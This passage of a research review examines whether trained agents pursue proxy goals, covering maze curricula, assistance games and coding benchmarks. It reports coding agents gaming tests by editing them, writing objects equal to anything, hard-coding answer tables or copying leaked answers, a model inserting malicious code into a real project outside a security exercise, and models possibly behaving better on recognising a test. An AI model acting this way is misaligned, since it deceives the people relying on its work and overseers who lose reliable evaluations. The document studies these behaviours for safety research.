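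In the experiment closest to this question, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes, built like language models, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The networks then had to take all the steps by themselves. Larger networks did better overall, and bias fell faster than variance as size increased. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps, which is the opposite of what pessimists fear.

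In existing language models, the effect of size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less consistent the longer a model reasoned or acted, across all the tasks and leading models they measured. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

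This weakens the general assumption that capability brings consistency, but it is little evidence about a wrong goal that has already survived training. The networks in the imitation task saw only examples that headed for the right point, so they had no proxy to learn. Hägele and colleagues believe that none of their tasks involved a meaningfully wrong reward, and they worry that with a badly specified one, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve. Their measure also adds up errors over many questions, so a wrong goal that governed behaviour in one question out of 1,000 could be perfectly consistent there and hardly affect the total.

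### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have tracked how skilfully agents pursue a surviving proxy goal as their general competence grows under a correct reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues come closest by measuring proxy returns, but they measured them at the end of training, in mazes that mice trained with any of the methods could already handle.

Brown and Young's agents kept old goals while they practised navigating to new ones, which is close to the situation in question. But their preference scores depend on both how much an agent favours an object and how often it reaches any object within 200 steps. If an agent's score for blue diamonds changed after it trained on red crosses, the change could come from its preference, its skill or both.

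## Do agents trained on varied tasks learn to infer what is wanted?

In the optimistic case, agents trained on enough different tasks learn to infer their goal from cues, which would make them less likely to keep pursuing a fixed proxy. The agent that Shah and colleagues paired with a misleading partner is a good test of this, because its makers had trained it to work out a hidden task by watching another player.

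### Learning a route from a partner

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, put agents in a 3D world with hills, obstacles and at least four coloured spheres. The first sphere an agent enters always earns a point. After that, the agent gains a point for entering the next sphere in a hidden order and loses a point for entering a wrong one. The program draws a new order for each episode. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in 12.

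A scripted bot that knows the order walks the route, so the agent can watch instead of guessing. The bot vanishes and returns at random during an episode, so the agent does better if it remembers what it saw. The reward doesn't depend on following the bot, but the researchers added a separate training signal for predicting the bot's position, and agents trained without it scored nothing.

To measure how much an agent learned from the bot, they compared its score with the bot present throughout (A_full), present for the first half (A_half) and absent (A_solo), relative to the bot's own score E:

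transmission = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E.

An agent that ignores the bot scores about 0. One that follows the bot perfectly but can't do the task without it scores 0.75, because A_full is E, A_half is E/2 and A_solo is 0. An agent that follows and remembers scores close to 1.

The same measure controlled the curriculum. Seven settings, including the size of the world, the density of obstacles and the speed of the bot, started in narrow ranges. The program widened a range when transmission at its edge rose above 0.85 and narrowed it when transmission fell below 0.75. This curriculum adapts to the agent by keeping it in worlds where watching the bot helps, not by targeting its failures.

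It made a large difference in complex worlds. The same team's earlier, longer account, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), reports that agents trained on a uniform mixture of the same settings reached only half the transmission score. Agents that started with the hardest settings hardly learned at all.

In the recall test, the bot walked the route for 900 steps and then disappeared for good. The agent kept scoring well for several more 900-step periods, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps. An agent trained with the bot always present could not continue without it.

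Every order also earned points in reverse, so Bhoopchand and colleagues could check whether the agent was copying the bot or finding its own route. In 1,000 trials, every lap the agent completed correctly went in the direction the bot had shown. The agent could also learn from recordings of a human player, though they all came from one member of the team.

### When the partner is wrong

The agent got negative reward by following a misleading partner, a bot that always went to a wrong sphere next. Shah and colleagues ran the test with five spheres and 100 random seeds. An agent that followed such a bot through 20 spheres would score 1 − 19 = −18 points, while one that stopped after the first penalty would score 0.

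One can still argue that this agent had learned to infer its task. The bot had been right throughout training, so its route was excellent evidence about the order, and it was reasonable for the agent to trust it at first. Shah and colleagues likewise describe the intended behaviour as following the bot until the agent observes the first penalty, then exploring.

Another episode is harder to reconcile with this reading. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the bot showed the correct route for 900 steps and then switched to an incorrect one, and the agent followed the bot. By then the agent had earned points on the correct route, and the recall test shows that it could remember a route for at least that long. If its goal had been to follow the order it had inferred, it should have kept to the correct route. This was a single episode, though, so it doesn't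 show how common the behaviour is.

The team also found a neuron in the agent's network that fired when the agent entered a sphere. The neuron fired less strongly when the sphere brought a penalty, unless the bot was present. Perhaps penalties affected the agent less while it was following the bot, but one neuron is weak evidence.

Both readings seem partly right. The agent learned to extract a hidden order from another player's movements, which is real inference, but it also learned the proxy goal of following its partner. Training could not separate the two, because none of the curriculum's seven settings could produce a distinguishing level, here one with a misleading bot. ACCEL had the same limitation, since its wall edits could not move the cheese out of the corner. Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest training with a variety of experts, including some whose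 objectives differ from the agent's.

The curriculum may even have strengthened the proxy. When the team trained an agent without a curriculum in a small, empty world with four spheres, it learned to follow the bot, then to remember the route, and finally to find the order by trial and error. In the last phase, its transmission score fell towards 0 while its points kept rising. An agent with this skill could fall back on trial and error when its partner misled it. The team made the worlds harder to keep later agents from reaching this phase, because they wanted to study imitation.

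Shah and colleagues tested only the agent from the expanding curriculum, so we don't know whether a more independent agent would have done better. Pessimists can fairly cite the result as a case where adaptive training made an agent more skilled at pursuing a proxy. But the designers built this curriculum so that following would stay worthwhile, which a curriculum that selected levels by regret would not have aimed to do.

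### Working out hidden rules

A DeepMind agent from the same year, AdA, did train with a regret-based curriculum. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, gave it tasks in a 3D world with rules for how objects change when they meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might disappear when they come near each other and leave a purple cube. The program could hide some or all of the rules. AdA had several trials at each task and kept its memory between them, while the world was reset. Its network did not change during the test, so any improvement came from what it remembered.

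With more trials, AdA improved on over 80 percent of the test tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players. In one of these, combining the wrong pair of objects led to a dead end. AdA tried different pairs in the early trials, and after it found the right pair, it collected those objects more efficiently.

Bauer and colleagues tested the curriculum's effect by comparing prioritized level replay with uniform sampling and with a simpler filter, which chose tasks by comparing AdA's score with that of a policy that did nothing. Both selective methods did much better than uniform sampling, and replay did best, particularly when the agent had many trials. Replay ranked tasks by estimated regret in the last trial only, so it favoured tasks on which AdA still fell short after having time to learn the rules. This probably explains why it helped most in later trials.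 The researchers ran each method only once for this comparison, but they say that results varied little between runs.

AdA is good evidence that selecting tasks by regret can train an agent to infer hidden facts. But those facts were about how the world worked, and AdA always received its goal in coded form. It also received its reward as an input, so it could test a guess about the rules. Someone who wants help usually can't supply a score after every step, and an agent may have to infer what they want from their words or actions alone.

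AdA could also learn from demonstrations, although it had never trained with them. When a teacher controlled its body in the first trial, AdA did better in later trials than it did without help, but worse than the teacher. However, AdA already had the goal, so the teacher was showing it how to reach the goal rather than which goal to pursue.

### Helping a person whose goal is hidden

Assistance games are more relevant to the question. In these games, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The assistant can earn more reward by working out the person's goal.

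*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets such a game in a version of Minecraft. The person has the plan of a house, but the assistant sees only the person's actions and the blocks placed so far. Each correct placement or removal of a block scores 1, and each incorrect one scores −1. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, and the researchers tested the assistants on houses that had not appeared in training.

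They first trained assistants with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Assistants that could see the plan easily learned to build houses. When the plan was hidden, basic PPO built essentially none of the house, and the best of several variants built 7 percent. Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy for the assistant to learn to predict the plan and act on its predictions at the same time. Early in training, the clearest signal was that placing or breaking a block usually loses points, so the assistant learned to do very little.

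This is evidence against the idea that agents automatically learn to infer intent as they become more competent. The algorithm barely learned to help, even though it could learn to build and the rewards favoured inferring intent. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could give the assistant a reason to stop the person from acting so that it could take those actions itself.

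In their own method, AssistanceZero, one part of the network predicts which block belongs in each place, another predicts what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses both predictions to plan the assistant's actions. The assistant built 27 percent of the house, and the simulated person needed 158 actions instead of 200. During training, the assistant learned to predict the plan by comparing its predictions with the true plans. The result therefore shows that a network can learn this kind of inference, but not that reward alone would teach it. The program also chose houses at random instead of targeting the assistant's failures.

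Human participants rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained mainly to imitate people and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how the first assistant responded to corrections. When a participant broke one or two wrong blocks, it would often break the others. This is better evidence that it inferred the goal than the fact that it saved people actions, because an assistant can be useful without knowing the goal. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes systems that correct a person's control of a robot without inferring the intended task, and notes that they may struggle with unfamiliar tasks.

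An assistant also needs to learn from simulated people who behave realistically. The simulated people that Laidlaw and colleagues trained using only reinforcement learning built houses much faster than real participants and predicted the participants' actions poorly. The best simulated people combined planning with imitation of five participants, recorded over 18 episodes.

The same action can mean different things depending on how a person tends to act. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) formalizes this for a task with two possible block shapes. Suppose that both shapes share a corner block. If the person always places that block first, the robot can't infer from this which shape they want, but it can if they place it first for only one of the shapes.

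Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a model to infer goals without ever showing it the correct answer. The model watches someone act, proposes several possible goals and gives each a probability q. Its reward is

Σ q log[P(actions | goal) × P(goal)] − Σ q log q,

where both sums run over the proposed goals. The first sum favours goals that are plausible and would explain the actions, and the second discourages the model from settling on one goal too soon. As an example, take two goals that were equally likely beforehand, where the observed actions have probability 0.4 under one and 0.1 under the other. The correct probabilities are then 80 and 20 percent, which earn −1.39. Certainty about the first goal earns −1.61, and so does an even split.

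In the tests, the model helped someone assemble coloured blocks or do household tasks, and the researchers measured how much sooner the person finished. A wrong guess could waste time, because the helper might work towards the wrong goal before changing course. Small models trained in this way beat slower methods that calculate the probabilities explicitly. But the training reward depends only on how well the model explains behaviour, and a planner can then use the model's answer to choose how to help. The results are therefore evidence about whether a model can infer what someone wants, but weaker evidence about whether an agent trained on reward alone would act on what it inferred.

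Assistance in general also has a theoretical limit. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study repeated games in which the assistant sees only the person's actions. They give efficient algorithms that approach 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best joint strategy would achieve, and prove that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. This is a worst-case result, so particular tasks may be much easier.

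### When a curriculum rewards reading the cue

Whether training on failures would teach an agent to read intent depends on how much reward it loses when it doesn't. In the earlier example, a maze contains cheese and a dish, and a sign points to the one that earns a reward of 1. Suppose reaching either object ends the episode. The table compares a mouse that always goes for the cheese with one that follows the sign, assuming both navigate perfectly.

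| Training levels | Always cheese | Follow the sign | Cost of ignoring the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese always earns the reward, and the sign always points to it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each earns it half the time, and the sign points at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Each earns it half the time, and the sign is always right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cheese earns it 99 percent of the time, and the sign is always right | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 |

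In the first case, the sign always agrees with the proxy goal of reaching the cheese, so ignoring it doesn't reduce reward. Neither mouse has any regret, and no choice among these levels could teach the first mouse to read the sign. If someone later pointed the sign at the dish, that mouse would still go for the cheese. In the second case, the sign varies but carries no information.

A failure-targeted curriculum could help most in the last case. Under domain randomization, a mouse that ignores the sign would lose reward in only one level out of 100, but its regret in that level is 1, so a regret-based program would replay that level often. If the program replayed nothing else, the mouse could learn to go for the dish every time. Levels where the cheese earns the reward would then have high regret and return to the buffer, and only a mouse that reads the sign would do well on both kinds of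 level.

The mouse will also learn to read the sign only if misreading it loses a lot of reward. If the mouse could try the cheese first and reach the dish ten steps later, a wrong guess would reduce the reward by only about 1 percent at a discount factor of 0.999, so the mouse would have little reason to learn to read the sign. The agent in the small world with four spheres was in a similar position once it could find the order by trial and error.

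Unreliable cues are a more serious problem for these curricula. Suppose each object earns the reward half the time and the sign is right in 80 percent of levels. Following the sign earns 0.8 on average and guessing earns 0.5, so domain randomization would teach the mouse to follow the sign. But a mouse that follows the sign has a regret of 1 wherever the sign is wrong, so these curricula would keep replaying those levels, and the sign would be wrong in nearly every level in the buffer. Under minimax regret, the best policy is to ignore the sign and guess, because guessing has an expected regret of 0.5 in every level, while following the sign has a worst-case regret of 1.

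People's instructions and actions are often imperfect evidence of what they want, so this could happen in practice. A designer could avoid it by letting the program choose the maze while leaving the sign's errors to chance, and by measuring regret against the best policy that sees only the sign.

These conditions also explain the mixed result with the spheres. The order varied between episodes, the bot's route revealed it, and the agent lost points for a wrong guess, so it learned to infer the order from the bot. The bot's reliability never varied, so the agent had no reason to learn when to stop trusting it. Adding misleading bots to the training should work better than adding misleading signs, because the agent could tell from the first penalty which kind of bot it had met, and would lose only a point or so by trusting a misleading one.

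## Do more capable language-model agents follow intent more closely?

If broad training improves an agent's reading of intent, the effect should be easiest to see in language models, which have learned far more about people than an agent in a maze has. Programming is a convenient place to look because a written specification states what the user wants, and passing the automated tests is a simpler goal that naturally serves as a proxy. Most of the evidence from programming concerns reward hacking rather than goal misgeneralization, because an agent that games the tests gets a good score. But it still shows whether more capable models do what the user intended when a shortcut is available.

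### Tests that contradict the specification

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing programming tasks so that no correct program could pass them. In the "one-off" version, they changed the expected answer in a single test. In the "conflicting" version, they added a test that contradicted an existing one, so that the same function call might have to return both 4 and 5. They told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that passed the tests had therefore gone against what the user asked for.

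The larger set has 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 54 percent of the conflicting tasks and 76 percent of the one-off tasks. Some models edited the tests, and GPT-5 once wrote an object that counted as equal to any piece of text. More capable models generally cheated more, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7.

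Each of these tasks makes the agent choose between the true goal of following the specification and the proxy goal of passing the tests. The cheating rate is therefore roughly the rate at which the agent chooses the proxy goal, multiplied by its competence at getting the tests to pass. Competence matters because a cheating agent usually has to do much of the real work to pass the ordinary tests, and then has to find a way around the impossible one. A weak model might therefore be quite willing to cheat and still fail.

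Two other results fit this reading. Models cheated more on tasks that were easier in their original form, and on the SWE-bench tasks, better tools raised both their honest performance and their cheating. (Zhong and colleagues offer another explanation for the effect of tools. They suspect that the models had mostly trained in such setups and were more inclined to cheat there.) So the rise in cheating with capability doesn't show that more capable models are less inclined to follow the specification. The fall among the Claude models is more informative, because greater competence should have raised their cheating rate. Since it fell instead, they probably chose the proxy less often.

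The instructions also made a large difference. On the conflicting version of 103 algorithmic problems, changing the wording reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 to 1 percent and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from over 85 to 33 percent. The loosest wording asked the model to pass all the tests, so some of the cheating was a reasonable response to an unclear request. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues also let models end a task by flagging it for a human. This reduced GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. GPT-5's competence was the same throughout, but it apparently could act on the user's intention when it had a clear way to do so.

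### Tests that leave something out

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) suggests the opposite. The researchers asked coding agents to build 30 systems, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then combined the features in ways the specification required. The measure is the gap between the two pass rates, so an agent that passes 95 percent of the visible tests and 60 percent of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 points.

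Every model scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller, though even the strongest model had some gap. The gap also grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of a reference program. Length is only a rough guide to the size of the gap, however, because the fit had an R² of 0.21.

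Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but much of it looks like ordinary failure to build a large system. Agents writing a database often handled each type of query in separate code. One such database passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because the separate parts could not share information. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this was not deliberate, and deliberate exploits were rare among the programs they inspected.

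The most blatant exploit was a C compiler that looked up stored answers instead of compiling programs. The agent had worked out the correct output for each visible test program in advance and put the outputs in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search program managing the agent's attempts kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests, so the selection rule was partly responsible for the result.

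A gap between visible and hidden test scores can also appear without any exploit. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, using a different and much larger set of tests. The compiler passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. Almost all the difference came from invalid programs that it should have rejected. The tests used in its development had never included such programs.

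Zhao and colleagues also showed the agents some tests that combined features. These work rather like distinguishing levels, because code that handles only separate features now loses points. For one database task, the gap shrank from 35 to 9 points. For the C compiler, it grew by 25 points, as the agents struggled to satisfy more tests on tightly connected code. The agents were revising programs rather than being retrained, but the same problem could arise in a curriculum, where exposing a shortcut helps only if the agent can learn the alternative.

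### How both results can hold

In *ImpossibleBench*, the tests conflict with the stated intention, so the agent has to choose between them. *SpecBench* has no such conflict, and a skilful enough programmer would pass every test. Greater competence therefore moves the two measures in opposite directions, even if the models' goals are the same. The numbers below are invented, on the assumption that every model passes all the visible tests in *SpecBench* without cheating and passes the hidden ones at a rate equal to its competence.

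| Model | Proxy choice rate | Competence | Cheating on impossible tasks | Gap on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 percent | 50 points |
| Stronger, same choices | 0.5 | 0.9 | 45 percent | 10 points |
| Stronger, chooses the proxy less | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18 percent | 10 points |

If both models choose the proxy equally often, the stronger model cheats more often and has a smaller gap, as in the published results. Both trends can therefore occur without a change in what the models are aiming at. If the stronger model also chooses the proxy less often, its cheating falls but its gap stays the same, so *SpecBench* would not detect the improvement.

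It helps to record success and shortcuts separately. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) did this for 13 models, on tasks that included searching large logs and training small predictive models. Every task had an honest solution but also offered shortcuts, such as a leftover file containing the answers. Harder versions required more honest work but kept the shortcuts unchanged.

| Model | Tasks solved | Shortcuts, standard tasks | Shortcuts, harder tasks |
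|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 percent | 0.0 percent | 1.2 percent |
| o3 | 87.9 percent | 11.8 percent | 19.6 percent |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 percent | 13.9 percent | 22.3 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 percent | 0.6 percent | 3.9 percent |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but only o3 took shortcuts on the standard tasks. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success rate and shortcut rate is about 0.26, which is weak evidence of a relationship with so few models. The success rate is also an imperfect measure of competence, because a run that copied the right answer from a leftover file counted as a success.

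The two DeepSeek models come closest to a controlled comparison. They share an architecture and initial training on text, but V3's later training relied mainly on worked examples, while R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning. R1-Zero solved only slightly more tasks than V3 but took shortcuts about 23 times as often, a difference that would be hard to explain by competence. Thaman doesn't attribute all of it to reinforcement learning, because the models' later training also differed in other ways.

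All 13 models took more shortcuts on the harder tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) likewise found that recent coding models mostly tried to look up answers, instead of working them out, when problems were hardest. This seems to contradict *ImpossibleBench*, where models cheated more on easier tasks. The likely explanation is that greater difficulty makes honest work take more effort when an honest solution exists, but mainly makes successful cheating harder when none does, as in *ImpossibleBench*. So a more competent model may take fewer shortcuts on a given task only because it gets stuck less often, and may start taking them again when its users give it harder work.

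Some of these shortcuts may also reflect a different view of what was allowed. Thaman's instructions didn't forbid reading the leftover files, and 72 percent of the shortcuts in models with visible reasoning came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient. A model that copies answers from such a file may have misjudged an unstated intention, but one that edits a test after being told not to has disregarded an instruction.

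### Consistent and inconsistent failure

The pessimistic case is about an agent that reliably pursues the same wrong goal, which a cheating rate can't establish. A model that cheats in 54 percent of attempts might always cheat on the same 54 tasks out of 100, or it might have a 54 percent chance of cheating on any attempt at any task.

*The Hot Mess of AI* splits error into consistent and inconsistent parts, which can distinguish a model that always cheats on the same tasks from one that cheats unpredictably. Suppose both cheat in 54 percent of runs, with an honest run scored as 0 and a cheating run as 1. If the model always cheats on the same tasks and never on the others, all of the error is consistent. If it has a 54 percent chance of cheating on each task, the consistent part is 0.54², or about 0.29, and the inconsistent part is 0.54 × 0.46, or about 0.25, which is 46 percent of the error.

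In the Qwen3 models, the inconsistent share of the error fell with model size on easy questions and rose, though less clearly, on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues judged difficulty by how long the largest model reasoned about a question. They traced the difference to the inconsistent part of the error, which shrank much more slowly with size on hard questions than on easy ones. The consistent part shrank at a similar rate on both.

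A model can become more reliable overall even as the inconsistent share of its error rises. Suppose the consistent part falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and the inconsistent part from 0.20 to 0.12. Total error falls from 0.50 to 0.22, while the inconsistent share rises from 40 to about 55 percent. A smaller share of the remaining error could then come from a stable wrong goal.

Hägele and colleagues compared a model's longer and shorter runs on each question in a science exam and each task in SWE-bench. Accuracy was similar, but errors were considerably less consistent in the longer runs, so the fact that harder tasks take longer does not fully explain the loss of consistency. This makes it less plausible that the agent is competently pursuing a proxy, because doing so over many steps requires it to keep working toward the same goal. An agent that keeps losing track of its goal has low competence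 at pursuing the proxy as well as the true goal.

The distinction also affects which remedies would work. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from one model, the inconsistent error fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging eight would leave about an eighth of it. The consistent error didn't change. Averaging therefore wouldn't correct a stable proxy goal, and it is rarely possible when an agent's actions can't be undone.

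### Knowing that an action is harmful

At least one capable model has failed very consistently. In July 2026, during a security exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project outside the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulation with growing evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person. When asked separately, the model increasingly judged the attack harmful, but it attacked just as often.

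This is a clear case of understanding a goal without adopting it. Going by the averages in *The Hot Mess of AI*, one might not expect the model to persist like this, although each replay began with the attack already under way. Clear instructions helped, as they had in *ImpossibleBench*. The model attacked in only 3 of 25 replays when its summary of its earlier work included an explicit section telling it not to.

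Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated security exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main explanation in its reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 percent | Practical barriers |
| Mythos 5 | 60 percent | Practical barriers |
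| Claude Opus 5 | 1 percent | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 percent | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 percent | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 percent | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 percent | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 percent | Out of scope or harmful |

The rate rose with capability from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, but it was far lower in Anthropic's later models. GPT-5.5's score of 0 is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have overcome them, which is a simple version of the pessimists' worry.

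The improvement in Anthropic's later models is hard to interpret, however. They raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs, and they may have behaved better because they recognized the test. GPT-6 Astra might act differently in a real exercise, because in 89 percent of its runs its reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated.

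Other results from 2026 are similarly mixed. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 percent of impossible coding problems, compared with 45 percent for the older Opus 4.6. When told not to cheat, Mythos Preview still cheated on 20 percent and Opus 4.6 on 37.5 percent. The problems are not the *ImpossibleBench* tasks, so these rates can't be compared directly with GPT-5's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is more capable than Mythos 5 on most tests and less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints, but that it did slightly worse than Opus 5 on a broader audit of misaligned behaviour.

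### Why these comparisons say little about curricula

Capable models differ from weaker ones in much besides competence. Their developers may have used different data or training rewards, or trained them specifically not to cheat. Any of these could explain why newer Claude models cheat less. If the cause was specific training against cheating, this would resemble adding distinguishing levels with a correct reward to a curriculum, and greater competence might have contributed nothing.

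How often agents take shortcuts depends on the setting as well as the model. Thaman reduced the average rate of shortcuts from 6.5 to 0.8 percent by measures such as protecting the grading files and limiting access to other files, with almost no effect on success. The models had not changed, so the drop is not evidence about their goals.

Even the better evidence comes from rather artificial tests. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for goal misgeneralization and for reward hacking as only "weakly plausible", meaning that each has some supporting evidence, but with significant weaknesses. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use.

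None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a failure-targeted curriculum. Gui's test problems provide the closest link, because they were chosen for having the most variation in a model's reward between attempts. The learnability score is similar in that it favours levels that an agent solves about half the time. Nearly every model tried to recover the answer on some of Gui's problems, so a curriculum that chose tasks this way might often give models problems where they may try a shortcut.

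Gui argues that the models learned the habit of looking up answers from training environments that leaked them. What a model learned in such an environment would depend on the reward. If the reward didn't penalize looking up the answer, a model that found it would earn full reward and have no regret, so a curriculum would treat the task as mastered. If the reward did penalize it, the same task would have high regret whenever a model looked up the answer, and the curriculum would keep selecting it.

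## How to measure competence and goal separately

An agent's true return alone can't show whether a curriculum has built competence or corrected a goal. Suppose a mouse gets the cheese in 45 percent of mazes where the cheese and a dish are in different places. It might always head for the cheese but get lost more than half the time, or it might navigate perfectly but often prefer the dish. If more training raises the figure to 60 percent, either its skill or its goal may have improved. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen et al., 2026) describes capability as a possible confounder in tests of an agent's goals, because an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal.

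### Levels with one object and levels with two

The most direct way to separate competence from goal is to count outcomes in levels built to test each one. In the dish task, a researcher can build levels with only the cheese, only the dish, or both in different places. The single-object levels measure how well the mouse reaches each object, and the two-object levels measure which one it pursues. The counts below are invented and assume 200 levels of each kind.

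| Result | Before more training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dish only: reached the dish | 180 | 190 |
| Cheese only: reached the cheese | 120 | 180 |
| Both: reached the dish | 90 | 95 |
| Both: reached the cheese | 60 | 90 |
| Both: reached neither | 50 | 15 |
| Dishes as a share of objects reached | 60 percent | 51 percent |
| Estimated proxy choice rate | 50 percent | 50 percent |

Before the extra training, the mouse's competence is 0.9 for the dish and 0.6 for the cheese. It reached 90 dishes in the two-object levels, so it must have headed for the dish about 90/0.9 = 100 times. It reached 60 pieces of cheese, which implies 60/0.6 = 100 attempts. The proxy choice rate is therefore 50 percent. In general, if the mouse reaches D dishes and C pieces of cheese, with competence c_D and c_C, the estimate is

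(D/c_D) / (D/c_D + C/c_C).

The simpler figure, the share of dishes among the objects reached, is biased towards whichever object is easier to reach. Here it falls from 60 to 51 percent even though the mouse's choices have not changed. The mouse has mainly become better at finding cheese, but a researcher who relied on this share would conclude that the training had weakened the wrong goal.

The estimated attempts should also add up to roughly the number of levels, as they do here. If they don't, the mouse's skill in single-object levels probably doesn't carry over to levels with two objects.

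The method works poorly for a mouse that doesn't care about cheese. Such a mouse might reach the dish in 190 of the dish-only levels and the cheese in 10 of the cheese-only levels. It can navigate, but its measured competence for cheese would be only 0.05, so reaching a single piece of cheese by accident would count as 20 attempts. One remedy is to use the same mazes for both tests and put the cheese in one test where the dish is in the other. If the mouse reaches the dish but not the cheese on the same square, it can navigate the route, and its score with dishes is the better measure of its skill.

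Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided the problem by checking competence in ordinary levels, where the cheese and the dish share a square, so a mouse with either goal has a reason to go there. But skill in one kind of level doesn't guarantee skill in another. In keys and chests, mice trained only on levels with ten keys and three chests did poorly on levels with three keys and ten chests.

Distance can also distort the choice. A mouse that likes both objects equally may take the nearer one, so a fair test needs routes of equal length. Arghal and colleagues used such routes to test GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, in grids drawn as text. In some grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them held a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs. It succeeded in 71.4 percent of runs, compared with 75.5 percent in identical grids without the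 key. A difference in path length can't explain the preference for the key, though a habit of favouring one side of the grid could explain some of it.

Sometimes an agent reaches one object only because that object lies on the path to the other. In the maze where agents had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, Langosco and colleagues left out the cases in which the only route to the gem ran through the line. The agents chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

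Not every proxy goal allows these tests. Every maze has a top-left corner, so a researcher can only wall it off, not remove it as they could a dish.

### Proxy return

Proxy return is easier to collect because it only requires scoring the trained agent with a second reward function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave a mouse 1 point for the dish in one task and 1 point for its first visit to the corner in another. But proxy return is roughly the choice rate multiplied by competence, so it can't show which one changed. In the table above, the mouse's average proxy return in the two-object levels rises from 0.45 to 0.475 (ignoring the small discount for delay), although it chooses the dish no more often.

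For some purposes that is the right number. If an empty corner were dangerous, the harm would depend on how often the agent got there, whatever the reason. But to find out whether a curriculum has corrected a goal, researchers also need the choice rate.

The rules of the task affect how to interpret the score. A mouse can't collect both the dish and a separate piece of cheese, because collecting either one ends the episode. But a mouse that crosses the corner on its way to the cheese gets the full score under both goals.

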